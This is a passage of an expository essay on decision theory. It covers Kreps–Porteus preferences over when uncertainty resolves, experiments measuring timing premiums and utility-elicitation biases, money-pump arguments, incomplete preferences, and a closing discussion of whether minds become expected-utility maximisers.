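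The consistency condition explains g. At the next date, the agent will rank lotteries by their expected scores, so it has to rank them the same way now. Two sets of numbers that give the same order are related by an increasing function, which needn't be a straight line. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, call the result "temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern utility" and show that an agent can still find its best plan by working backwards.

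### One past, two utility functions

Suppose the fruit-eater has finished its week of apples. On Sunday evening it will get an orange or nothing, depending on a coin toss, and we can toss the coin in the morning or just before it eats. In the evening, the orange scores 1 and nothing scores 0. If the agent squares the evening's expected score in the morning, so that g(x) = x², the two options score

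- morning toss: 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5
- evening toss: (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0)² = 0.25.

The agent wants to know early. If g is the square root instead, the morning toss still scores 0.5 but the evening toss scores about 0.71, so the agent would rather wait. Skiadas explains that an agent prefers to learn early when g curves upwards and late when it curves downwards.

No utility function on what the agent eats can represent either preference. Such a function assigns one number to eating the orange and another to eating nothing, and both tosses give each result with probability 0.5, so their expected utilities are the same.

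The problem also appears when we measure the agent's utility for an apple. With evening lotteries, the apple's utility is 0.4, as before. With morning lotteries and squaring, the sure apple scores 0.4² = 0.16 and a chance p of an orange scores p, so the apple's utility is 0.16. Both measurements are correct and the agent's rankings don't conflict, but "the utility of an apple after a week of apples" has no definite value until we say when the agent learns each lottery's result.

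A single utility function exists if g is a straight line at every date, so that g(x) = r + m·x with m above 0. Averaging before or after applying g then gives the same result, and we can combine the formulas for all dates into one function on payoff sequences. This is also the only way for the agent to be indifferent to timing in general, because indifference requires

g(p·x + (1 − p)·y) = p·g(x) + (1 − p)·g(y)

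for all scores x and y and every probability p, and only a straight line satisfies this. The same formula, with a reward r and a multiplier m, followed earlier from memorylessness. There it had to be a straight line because the lotteries didn't record when the agent learned their results.

Faria points out that Kreps and Porteus keep dynamic consistency but give up the reduction of compound lotteries. They therefore treat an early toss and a late toss with the same odds as different lotteries.

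### Consistency, timing and risk

Economists, however, mostly use the Kreps–Porteus theory to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. Skiadas illustrates why with a single toss that decides whether the agent gets $100 every day for ten years or nothing at all. Most people would call this riskier than the daily tosses, but a utility function that adds up a value for each day's payment gives both the same expected utility, because each day has an even chance of $100 in both cases.

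Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) explain in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that standard theories can't combine three attractive properties when the agent may face any set of options.

| Theory | Consistent over time | Allows indifference to timing | Separates risk from time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard expected utility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kreps–Porteus | Yes | Only as expected utility | Not fully |
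| Certainty equivalents | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

The most popular version of the Kreps–Porteus theory, due to Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, has one parameter for relative risk aversion and another for the elasticity of substitution between periods. We can choose both freely, but together they determine whether the agent prefers to learn early or late. It prefers to learn early whenever its risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity. If we raise its risk aversion to see how a more cautious agent would save, we may also make it keener to learn early.

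The method in the last row of the table extends Selden's certainty-equivalent method to several periods, with a separate certainty equivalent for each future date. Under this method, it makes no difference when the agent learns the results, but the agent may want to change its plans.

For example, suppose a person is neutral about risk within each period, so certainty equivalents are averages, and ranks sure amounts by log c2 + log c3, or equivalently by the product of c2 and c3. A coin toss comes before the second period. On tails, the person gets 2 and then 10. On heads, they can choose between 4 in both periods and 2 followed by 9. Before the toss, planning to take 4 and 4 on heads gives averages of 3 and 7, with a product of 21, while planning to take 2 and 9 gives averages of 2 and 9.5, with a product of 19. They therefore plan to take 4 and 4. Once the coin has landed heads, the products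 are 16 and 18, so they take 2 and 9 instead. They had planned on 4 and 4 because it would balance the low second-period amount on tails, which is no longer possible.

Kubler and colleagues show that this conflict disappears in some investment problems. They assume the investor has constant relative risk aversion and a constant elasticity of substitution. The investor's plans are then consistent if and only if, at each date, the best portfolio has the same certainty-equivalent return whatever has happened before. When this condition holds, the fraction of wealth the investor saves and the mix of assets they hold at each date don't depend on how wealthy they have become, so they have no reason to depart from the plan.

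Under this condition, the Epstein–Zin formula with the same parameters gives exactly the same saving and investments. Two people could therefore make identical choices in the market even though one would pay to learn their future consumption early and the other wouldn't. We could tell them apart only by offering them early information, which isn't available in the market.

For returns that don't meet the condition, Kubler and colleagues estimate how much a sophisticated certainty-equivalent investor loses compared with a resolute one. With a relative risk aversion of 10 and returns based on earlier research, the loss is about 1% of consumption for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% for an elasticity of 1.5. These losses are small enough to accept for the sake of keeping the other two properties, at least for an economist building a model.

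### What people pay to know early

The timing premium is the share of consumption that someone would give up to learn all their future consumption now, even though they can't use the information. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) argued that economists had ignored the timing premiums their theories imply. In one well-known model of asset prices, people would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption, which is hard to believe.

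Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, measured the premium in an experiment. They offered time instead of money, because early news about money helps people plan their spending. Their 61 participants, mostly undergraduates in Berlin, made their choices in a first session and came back one week and five weeks later. Each return visit lasted 90 minutes, or 180 half-minute units, which participants divided between watching YouTube and a deliberately boring task, moving sliders on a screen.

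In the choices about timing, a coin toss gave participants either 170 or 10 units of YouTube on the last visit. They chose whether the toss took place at the end of the first session or at the start of the last visit. The early toss came with 100 units of YouTube on the middle visit, while the late toss came with an amount that varied from 30 to 170 units across 14 choices. Someone who was indifferent between the two when the late toss came with 110 units would give up 10 units out of an expected 190 to know early, a premium of 5.3%.

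The average premium was 4.52%, but the median was 0. About 59% of participants had a premium below 2%, 26% had one between 2% and 10%, and 15% had one above 10%. Two people gave up more than a third of their YouTube time, and nobody strongly preferred the late toss.

Meissner and Pfeiffer then used 42 other choices to estimate each participant's attitudes to risk and time, and calculated the premium that the Epstein–Zin formula predicted. If the formula were right, the measured premium should rise by one percentage point for each one-point rise in the predicted premium. Instead, it fell by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.13, so they found no significant link. The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports an average premium of around 5% and a negative correlation. According to Kubler and colleagues, it found that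 roughly 40% of participants were indifferent to timing.

Errors in estimating people's attitudes would hide a real link, so the 2017 result is only weak evidence against the formula. But such errors wouldn't normally turn a positive link into a negative one. The size of the premium is harder to generalise, because waiting five weeks to learn about an afternoon of sliders is very different from waiting decades to learn how your life will go. *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices* examines the prices of stock options before the US Federal Reserve's announcements and finds support for a preference for early information. Those investors have much more at stake, but the evidence is less direct because it relies on a theorem connecting their preferences to risk premia.

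### Pope and Selten's objection

Pope and Selten object to the Kreps–Porteus axioms. They think timing should matter less as one result approaches certainty. If you have a 99.9999% chance of an orange, you hardly need to know early whether you will get it. They consider theories that give each pair of an outcome x and a date τ a number z(x, τ), and score a lottery by the expected value of these numbers. As the chance of x approaches 1, the lottery's score approaches z(x, τ). Timing therefore stops mattering near certainty only if z(x, τ) is the same for every date, in which case timing doesn't matter at any probability.

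The proof is correct, but it doesn't seem to apply to Kreps and Porteus. In the squaring example, a chance p of an orange scores p with a morning toss and p² with an evening toss. Timing therefore changes the score by 0.25 at even odds but only by about 0.01 at 99%, and the difference shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Kreps and Porteus rank all evening lotteries by an expected value, but they apply g before comparing them with morning lotteries, and p² isn't an expected value of fixed numbers.

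Pope and Selten have a better objection to the independence axiom. A patient has a rare nerve disease. In 50 months it will cause blindness with probability 0.45, a complete loss of balance with probability 0.45, and no harm with probability 0.1. The patient will learn which outcome to expect after 46 months. A treatment would remove the danger to the patient's balance but raise the chance of blindness to 0.9. Suppose the patient would slightly prefer a 0.9 chance of losing their balance to a 0.9 chance of blindness. Going untreated is an even mixture of these two prospects, so independence implies that the patient should prefer it to the treatment. But the patient might reasonably take the treatment to know what to prepare for, and start learning Braille.

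The Braille lessons are a practical reason, like Anna's steak, and an ordinary utility function can include them. Suppose blindness has utility −5 for a patient who has prepared for it and −10 for one who hasn't, losing one's balance has utilities −4 and −9 respectively, and staying healthy has utility 0. If the patient has time to prepare for only one of the two conditions, the treatment has expected utility 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. Going untreated has expected utility −6.3, whichever condition they prepare for. A 0.9 chance of losing their balance would have expected utility −3.6, so the patient has all the preferences in the example without violating independence over complete futures.

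A patient might also take the treatment only because they hate not knowing whether they will go blind or lose their balance. The Kreps–Porteus formula can't represent this if the outcomes are only blindness, loss of balance and health, because it always ranks a mixture of two lotteries with the same date between those two lotteries. I think Pope and Selten are right that this patient needn't be irrational. They recommend listing everything that would please or distress the person at each stage of waiting, but they don't say how to combine these into a number.

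### Whether the waiting is part of the future

Hope and anxiety happen to people, so we could include them in the description of the future. Faria argues against this with another example, in which Anna is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. The price will be the same whenever she checks, but she puts it off so that bad news won't spoil her day. We could add "doesn't know yet" to the outcomes of going later. Faria replies that hope depends on all the possible results of an option together, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. Faria also thinks Anna's choices would be harder to explain and predict if we hid her motive inside the outcomes. She prefers the Kreps–Porteus theory, which represents the preference about timing explicitly.

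But if futures are complete, they already include Anna's afternoon of not knowing and the moment she reads the price. Checking now and checking later therefore lead to different futures, even if she pays the same. The Kreps–Porteus agent lacks a single utility function on payoff sequences, which omit these details, but it might still have one on complete futures.

Pope and Selten's proof helps explain why adding only the date on which the agent learns the result isn't enough. If "an orange, after an evening toss" and "nothing, after an evening toss" each had a fixed number, the expected value would rise in a straight line with p, the chance of an orange, but p² doesn't. The future also has to include how likely the orange seemed while the agent waited. We could then assign the number p to getting an orange after waiting with a chance p, and 0 to getting nothing. The expected value would be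 p × p = p², as required.

We can write this function down, but we can't find it by the von Neumann–Morgenstern method. The method would require the agent to treat as certain a whole future in which it waits with an even chance of an orange and then gets one. But if that future were certain, the agent wouldn't have an even chance while it waited. Hammond's version of the fair toss between Abigail and Benjamin had the same problem.

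In a model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, which Pope and Selten also discuss, the outcomes are the agent's emotional states. Its feelings in the first period depend on the lottery it still faces, and it maximises the expected utility of its feelings over two periods. This makes some of the comparisons easier to imagine, since a person can consider a 30% chance of a day's anxiety without pretending to be unsure of something they know. But to predict what the agent will choose, we would need to know how each lottery makes it feel.

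We can use the Kreps–Porteus formula without knowing whether the fruit-eater is curious, anxious or merely impatient. We can work out its g by comparing morning and evening tosses with different odds, then use g to predict its other choices.

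## What an agent's choices must be like for the definition to apply

We can work out the fruit-eater's utilities only if it compares a great many lotteries. An economist who treats preferences as patterns of choice would say that, given w, the agent prefers f to g if it would choose f over g in w. But the agent reaches the end of w only once and makes one choice there, so it makes almost none of the choices we would need to observe.

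### One past, one offer

Even a coarse version of ≽_A covers many pairs of lotteries. If we allow only the three fruit futures and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 66 lotteries, which make 2,145 pairs. The agent might choose between the lotteries in one pair on Sunday, but if we then ask about another pair, its past is different because it now includes answering our first question.

We could give the agent a form that lists all 2,145 pairs, pick one line at random, and carry out its choice on that line, but we couldn't use the form to check whether the agent satisfies the independence axiom. A completed form is itself a lottery over the lines, so the answer on one line is guaranteed to match the agent's ranking of that pair only if the other lines don't affect the answer. Assuming they don't means assuming independence.

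Complete pasts raise a further problem, because w then includes any offer the agent has received. The agent faces at most one offer in w, so it can't choose between any other pair. "Would choose f over g in w" therefore has to mean that the agent would choose f if offered f and g in a past that is otherwise as much like w as possible.

Changing the offer can also change how an agent evaluates the options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent that gets an offer comes to believe that it has one, and its evaluation of the options may depend on its beliefs. For example, to compare someone's desires for peace in Syria and for being able to play the piano, we might ask them to choose between peace and a lottery that gives peace with probability 1/4 and the ability to play the piano with probability 3/4. Anyone who really faced this choice could infer that either Syria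 is at peace or they can play the piano.

Carlsmith avoids these problems by moving the choice outside the world. In his thought experiment, you are in heaven with God, who is deciding which world to create. Neither of you is part of any world he might create, and once you have decided, neither of you will ever have existed. God asks you to choose between lotteries over whole worlds, which he runs with a wheel he can divide in any proportions. You can think for as long as you like and send out a ghost of yourself to inspect the worlds. If you are indifferent, God tosses a coin. If you refuse to choose, he throws the lotteries to his dog, Fido, and picks the one Fido drools on more.

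This handles the case of Maurice, who thought it cowardly to turn down the mountains. Each world already includes the travel agent's offer, but Maurice's choice in heaven isn't an event in any world, so it can't make him a coward.

Carlsmith accepts that some might object that all real choosing and preferring happens inside the world. I think this objection is serious for preferences given a past. God could restrict his list to worlds that begin with a week of apples, but the person choosing in heaven hasn't just spent a week eating apples. Nor does that person crave Parfit's drug. We could stipulate that the person arrives with the tastes they would have at the end of w, but then we would already need to know those tastes.

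### Choices as evidence

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that we need at least two notions of preference. One describes what the agent would choose if it faced the choice. The other describes how it ranks the options by its present beliefs and desires. Von Neumann's method at best derives utilities from the second.

If a preference is a mental state, a choice is only evidence of it, and that evidence can mislead, as when someone takes an apple over a banana because they wrongly think the banana is made of wax. It is also hard to tell a weak preference from indifference by looking at a choice, since an indifferent agent still has to take something. But the agent can have a ranking after w without facing 2,145 choices, and we can learn about it from what the agent says and how it chooses on similar occasions.

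This makes completeness much harder to satisfy. As DiGiovanni pointed out about Hammond's theorem, an agent can always choose something without having complete preferences. It may also have no view about how two options compare until we ask. In that case, we hope it at least gives the same answer however we put the question.

### Two ways to measure the same utility

The two usual ways to measure someone's utility for money both involve finding a point of indifference. In the certainty equivalence method, we describe a gamble and ask what sure amount they would find exactly as good. In the probability equivalence method, we describe a sure amount and ask what chance of a prize they would find exactly as good. We used the second method to find the fruit-eater's utility for an apple.

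Suppose somebody says that an even chance of $100 or nothing is as good as a sure $50. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, then $50 has utility 0.5. If they are then asked what chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, is as good as a sure $50, they should say 0.5. If they say 0.6, their utility for $50 depends on which question they answer.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking each participant a question of one kind and later a related question of the other kind. They found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments, which covered gains and losses and both orders of the questions. The size of the discrepancy depended strongly on the participant's initial attitude to risk and on whether the question was about gains or losses. The test doesn't presuppose expected utility.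 Someone who treats a 50% chance as if it were 40% should still pass, because they would distort it the same way both times.

*Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) re-examined utility curves published by other researchers, looking at the part of each curve below a target level of wealth or return. In studies where people named sure amounts, 16 of 17 of these parts showed risk seeking. In studies where they named probabilities, 9 of 11 showed risk aversion. The studies had different participants, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But the published version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), also reports that people generally seek risk more when they name sure amounts.

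In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) randomly assigned 136 students to the two methods, which removed the problem of different groups. The students who matched sure amounts were almost risk neutral, and those who matched probabilities were between three and four times as likely to show risk aversion. Another 76 students answered both kinds of question and showed the same pattern.

Sprenger, like Hershey and Schoemaker, explains the difference by what people treat as their starting point. Sprenger uses a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare each result with what they expected. Suppose a result's score is its amount in dollars, plus any gain over the expected amount, minus twice any shortfall.

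- If we fix a sure $50 and vary the gamble, the person expects $50. Winning $100 scores 100 + 50 = 150, and winning nothing scores 0 − 2 × 50 = −100. A 0.6 chance of winning scores 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 100 = 50, which matches the sure $50.
- If we fix the even gamble and vary the sure amount, the person expects $100 or nothing, each with probability 0.5. A sure $50 is then equally likely to be a gain or a loss of $50, so it scores 50 + 25 − 50 = 25. Keeping the gamble scores 50 on average for the winnings, plus 25 for the 1/4 chance of winning after expecting nothing, minus 50 for the 1/4 chance of the reverse. This is also 25, so the matching amount is $50.

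So the same person gives $50 a utility of 0.6 in one case and 0.5 in the other, without making any mistake in answering.

The question is part of the past, so we could say that each answer belongs to a different w. But that makes it hard to measure a whole utility function. Under the same scoring rule, the matching probabilities for a sure $20, $50 and $80 are 0.27, 0.6 and 0.86, while someone who expects $50 throughout has utilities of 0.24, 0.6 and 0.84. The matching probabilities look like one utility function, but the person had different expectations when giving each one.

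We also can't apply a standard correction. According to *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989), the direction and size of the bias depend on the probabilities and amounts in the gamble, and showing people explicit anchors can change both.

Morrison (2000), in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, found a similar problem with health. She asked 28 students to imagine an injury from a road accident. They could live with it or have a treatment that would either cure them completely or kill them, and they stated the chance of failure that made this choice hardest. Morrison then started from the treatment with that chance of failure and asked which state of health, if offered for certain instead, would make the choice hardest.

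If both answers were points of indifference, the state at the end should be exactly as good as the injury at the start. A week later, the students chose between the two. For an injury that took away the use of both arms and legs, 25 of the 28 preferred the state they had ended with, 3 had no preference and nobody preferred the original injury. The other three injuries gave the same pattern. Morrison attributes this to people becoming attached to whatever they are given in a question and wanting something better in exchange. The sample was small and the injuries were imaginary, but careless answers are unlikely to explain such one-sided results.

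### Indifference and having no preference

Before giving their final answer, Morrison's students put a tick beside the chances at which they were sure they would take the treatment and a cross beside those at which they were sure they wouldn't. They could leave the chances in between unmarked. Von Neumann's method needs a single chance at which a person is indifferent, but a person may have only a range of chances at which they are unsure.

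Suppose that after its week of apples, the fruit-eater prefers a sure apple to any chance of an orange up to 0.3, prefers the gamble if the chance is 0.6 or more, and has no preference in between. The small-improvement test shows that this lack of preference isn't indifference, because raising the chance of an orange from 0.4 to 0.45 improves the gamble, but the agent still doesn't prefer it to the apple. The two careers that differed slightly in pay followed the same pattern.

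The test for telling indifference from an inability to compare relies on indifference being transitive. Someone who prefers $36 to $35 may find neither sum better or worse than a coin toss for $100. They could be indifferent between the toss and each sum, as in Fishburn's example, or unable to compare them. Their choices fit both descriptions, so we would have to ask them which is right.

Without completeness, we have to restate continuity, because there may be no gamble that the agent finds exactly as good as the apple. But we can still use utility functions. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that, under the remaining conditions, there is a function that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent strictly prefers L to M. For the fruit-eater, we can give the orange 1, getting nothing 0, and the apple any number strictly between 0.3 and 0.6. We can't recover the agent's ranking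 from one such function, because it also orders pairs that the agent can't compare.

Later work by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) keeps a whole set of utility functions. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility:

L ≽_w M exactly when Σ_f L(f) · u(f) ≥ Σ_f M(f) · u(f) for every u in the set.

The fruit-eater's set contains every function that assigns 1 to an orange, 0 to nothing and a number from 0.3 to 0.6 to an apple. An even chance of an apple or nothing has an expected utility from 0.15 to 0.3, depending on the function. The agent prefers this gamble to a 0.1 chance of an orange, prefers a 0.35 chance of an orange to the gamble, and can't compare the gamble with a 0.2 chance of an orange.

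Carlsmith thinks people should fill such gaps. He argues that someone who is indifferent can happily leave the decision to Fido, but someone who can't compare two worlds isn't indifferent between them, so leaving it to Fido needlessly gives up a chance to act. This seems to me a better argument for choosing than for having a preference. A person who can't compare two careers can pick one and commit to it without thinking it better than the other.

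### The money pump, premise by premise

The best-known argument for the axioms is that agents who violate them will pay money and get nothing in return, as in the taxi example. But this argument has several premises. Suppose an agent has a pear, and a trader offers to swap it for an apple, then the apple for an orange, then the orange for a pear, charging $1 each time. If the agent accepts all three trades, it ends up with a pear again and $3 less.

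1. The agent prefers an apple to a pear, an orange to an apple, and a pear to an orange.
2. Each preference is strong enough that the agent would pay $1 to act on it.
3. The preferences stay the same whatever the agent has already traded or turned down.
4. At each offer, the agent chooses by its preferences among the things it can still get.
5. It is a mistake to end up with a pear and $3 less when the agent could have kept the pear and the money.

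If premises 1 to 4 hold and the agent doesn't foresee the later offers, it makes all three trades. By premise 5, it has made a mistake, and according to the argument, its preferences are at fault.

The third premise matters most for preferences given a past. Each trade adds something to the past, so the agent makes its first choice after w, its second after w and one trade, and its third after w and two trades. Each choice shows one preference from a different ranking, and all three rankings could be transitive.

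Suppose the fruit-eater gets fruit delivered weekly. After a week of apples it pays $1 to switch to oranges, and after a week of oranges it pays $1 to switch back. Every two weeks it has the same order as before and $2 less, but it got the variety it wanted, and neither ≽_A nor ≽_O contains a cycle.

Not everybody who loses money can use this explanation. Carlsmith imagines someone who pays to trade an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple, and who then claims to like apples more than they did at the start. That may be true, but if their tastes didn't change, they have lost money by their own standards, even if some utility function fits the trades. We could test whether their tastes changed by offering them the whole series of trades at once, as with the taxi rides, which requires only one choice after one past.

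The fourth premise has its own difficulty, because an agent that can see where the trades lead may refuse the first one. Johan Gustafsson, who defends these arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), uses a pump that also works on agents with foresight. With the same cyclic preferences, the agent gets these offers:

- It can buy an orange for $1 and stop, or wait.
- If it waits, it can have an apple for free and stop, or wait again.
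- If it waits again, it can have either a pear or an orange for free.

The agent works backwards from the last step, where it would take the pear because it prefers pears to oranges. At the second step it would therefore compare an apple with a pear and take the apple. So at the first step it compares an orange for $1 with an apple and buys the orange, which it could have had for free by waiting twice.

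Only one trade takes place, so the agent's past doesn't change between payments. But its reason for paying depends on what it expects to prefer after turning down two offers, so premise 3 is now an assumption about that expectation. The argument also assumes consequentialism, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. A resolute agent could plan to wait for the free orange and then take it.

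Other axioms have their own money pumps. Carlsmith describes one for continuity, taken from Gustafsson. Suppose someone would pay more than $5 to have a gourmet meal instead of a burger, but prefers the burger to any gamble between the gourmet meal and torture. They would then pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of torture from the gourmet meal, and would pay as much however small the chance was. So they would pay for something arbitrarily close to nothing. Carlsmith finds this less convincing than the other pumps, because someone may regard torture as infinitely bad.

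### Whether gaps in preferences cost anything

To exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, we need two options that differ slightly and a third that the agent can't compare with either. Suppose the fruit-eater has an apple and a dollar, and can't compare a ticket that gives a 0.45 chance of an orange with either the apple and dollar together or the apple alone. It might swap the apple and dollar for the ticket, then swap the ticket for the apple, which would leave it with the same apple but without the dollar.

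The argument is that this agent may make either swap, since its preferences rule out neither. Unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, it doesn't have to make either one.

Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent without a utility function must choose something worse than it could have had. People often cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives as proof that it must, but those theorems show only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function. A money-pump argument for completeness needs further premises about how the agent chooses, and Thornley thinks these are doubtful.

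He proposes that the agent follow a policy: after turning down an option, never choose anything it likes less than that option. The fruit-eater turned down an apple plus a dollar, so it now refuses the apple alone and keeps the ticket. The policy never requires it to act against its preferences, because it has no preference between the ticket and the apple. Frieda, by contrast, could keep to her plan only by taking a gamble when she preferred the sure million.

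The policy violates consequentialism, since whether the agent accepts the apple depends on what it turned down earlier. If preferences are dispositions to choose, we would have to say that turning down the dollar gave the agent a preference for the ticket over the apple. If preferences are mental states, the agent's ranking hasn't changed, and it is only being careful about how it chooses between options it doesn't rank.

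Carlsmith raises a different problem. An agent that starts with only the apple and refuses to swap things it can't compare will miss the chance to swap the apple for the ticket, and then the ticket for an apple and a dollar. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't turned down anything better than the apple. To avoid this, the agent has to look ahead, notice that one available plan ends with an apple and a dollar, and rule out keeping the apple alone.

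*Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with gaps in their preferences also have a reason to fill them. For example, suppose an agent's set contains two utility functions, and a coin flip will decide which of two swaps the agent can make.

| | Change in first utility | Change in second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Swap on heads | +3 | −1 |
| Swap on tails | −1 | +3 |

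Once the coin has landed, the agent can't compare swapping with not swapping, so it might always refuse. But before the toss, a plan to accept whichever swap comes up raises both expected utilities by 1, so the agent strictly prefers this plan to refusing both swaps. If it carries out the plan, it behaves like an agent that adds the two utilities.

I think Thornley is right that the theorems don't show what people cite them for. The replies show that an agent with gaps in its preferences has to plan ahead to avoid losses, and that good planning can make it behave as if its preferences were complete. But the gaps may still be there, so an observer who found a single utility function that fits its choices might be measuring its plan rather than how it ranks the futures.

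### Minds that change while we ask

In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Anna Salamon questions whether minds have to become expected utility maximisers as they get smarter. She uses "VNM-agent" to mean something that always maximises a utility function that never changes. People and language models sometimes act like this, perhaps because they are converging on what any smart mind would become, or perhaps because they are imitating a simple piece of mathematics that people have told them to admire. Salamon suspects that other patterns could also sustain themselves, at least for a while.

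In the discussion below the post, she lists assumptions that she thinks people make when they apply the theorem to real minds:

- Nothing outside the agent rewards or punishes it for how its mind works. In practice, a ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and a person can gain friends by adopting ethics that those friends want them to follow.
- It costs nothing for the agent to keep control of its own mind. A company that hires brilliant young scientists often has to pay extra if it wants to stop them from disrupting its goals.
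- The agent satisfies independence.
- It cares about outcomes in the world, not about how it makes decisions.
- Its ideas reliably refer to things in the world, so that it can choose actions for their real results.

Salamon gives an economy as an example of something that gains power without satisfying independence, and credits the example to Scott Garrabrant. Some people care a lot about a particular event and spend money preparing for it. If it doesn't happen, they have less money left and so less influence over everything else.

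Suppose a town builds whatever attracts the most money. Ann has $60 and wants a library, and Bob has $40 and wants a park. With no risk of a flood, the town builds the library. Now suppose there is an even chance of a flood that would prevent either project. Ann spends $30 on sandbags, so if the flood doesn't come, Bob has more money and the town builds the park. Adding the same chance of a flood to both options has reversed the town's choice, which violates independence.

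Salamon calls economies only a possible example, because she doesn't know of any mathematics that explains how an economy could protect itself against invaders and thieves. She also doesn't know how a VNM-agent could protect itself, for instance against part of its own processor acquiring new goals.

One commenter, Habryka, objects that only one item on Salamon's list, independence, belongs to the theorem. He thinks the real test is roughly whether somebody can exploit the agent with a series of bets. An agent can pass this test even if it cares about how its own mind works, and it doesn't need to store a utility function or know what it is. Salamon replies that the axioms describe an agent with preferences over lotteries, and that it's hard to say what this means without a mind that persists.

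Steven Byrnes argues that the betting test works only for agents that care exclusively about the distant future. An agent that also cares about what it does along the way can agree that its behaviour loses bets and still want to behave that way. Another commenter points out that Gustafsson's money pumps assume decision-tree separability, which an agent gives up if it sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned anything.

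For a single past, I think Habryka is right about the theorem. If an agent has a ranking at the end of w that satisfies the axioms, u_w exists, even if the agent wants something else a minute later. But Salamon's point matters when we try to find u_w from choices. We need many answers, and each comes after a slightly different past, so the agent's preferences have to stay the same while we ask. A person's preferences often stay the same for an afternoon. The town's may not, because any bet that Ann and Bob settle changes how much money each has to spend on the next question.
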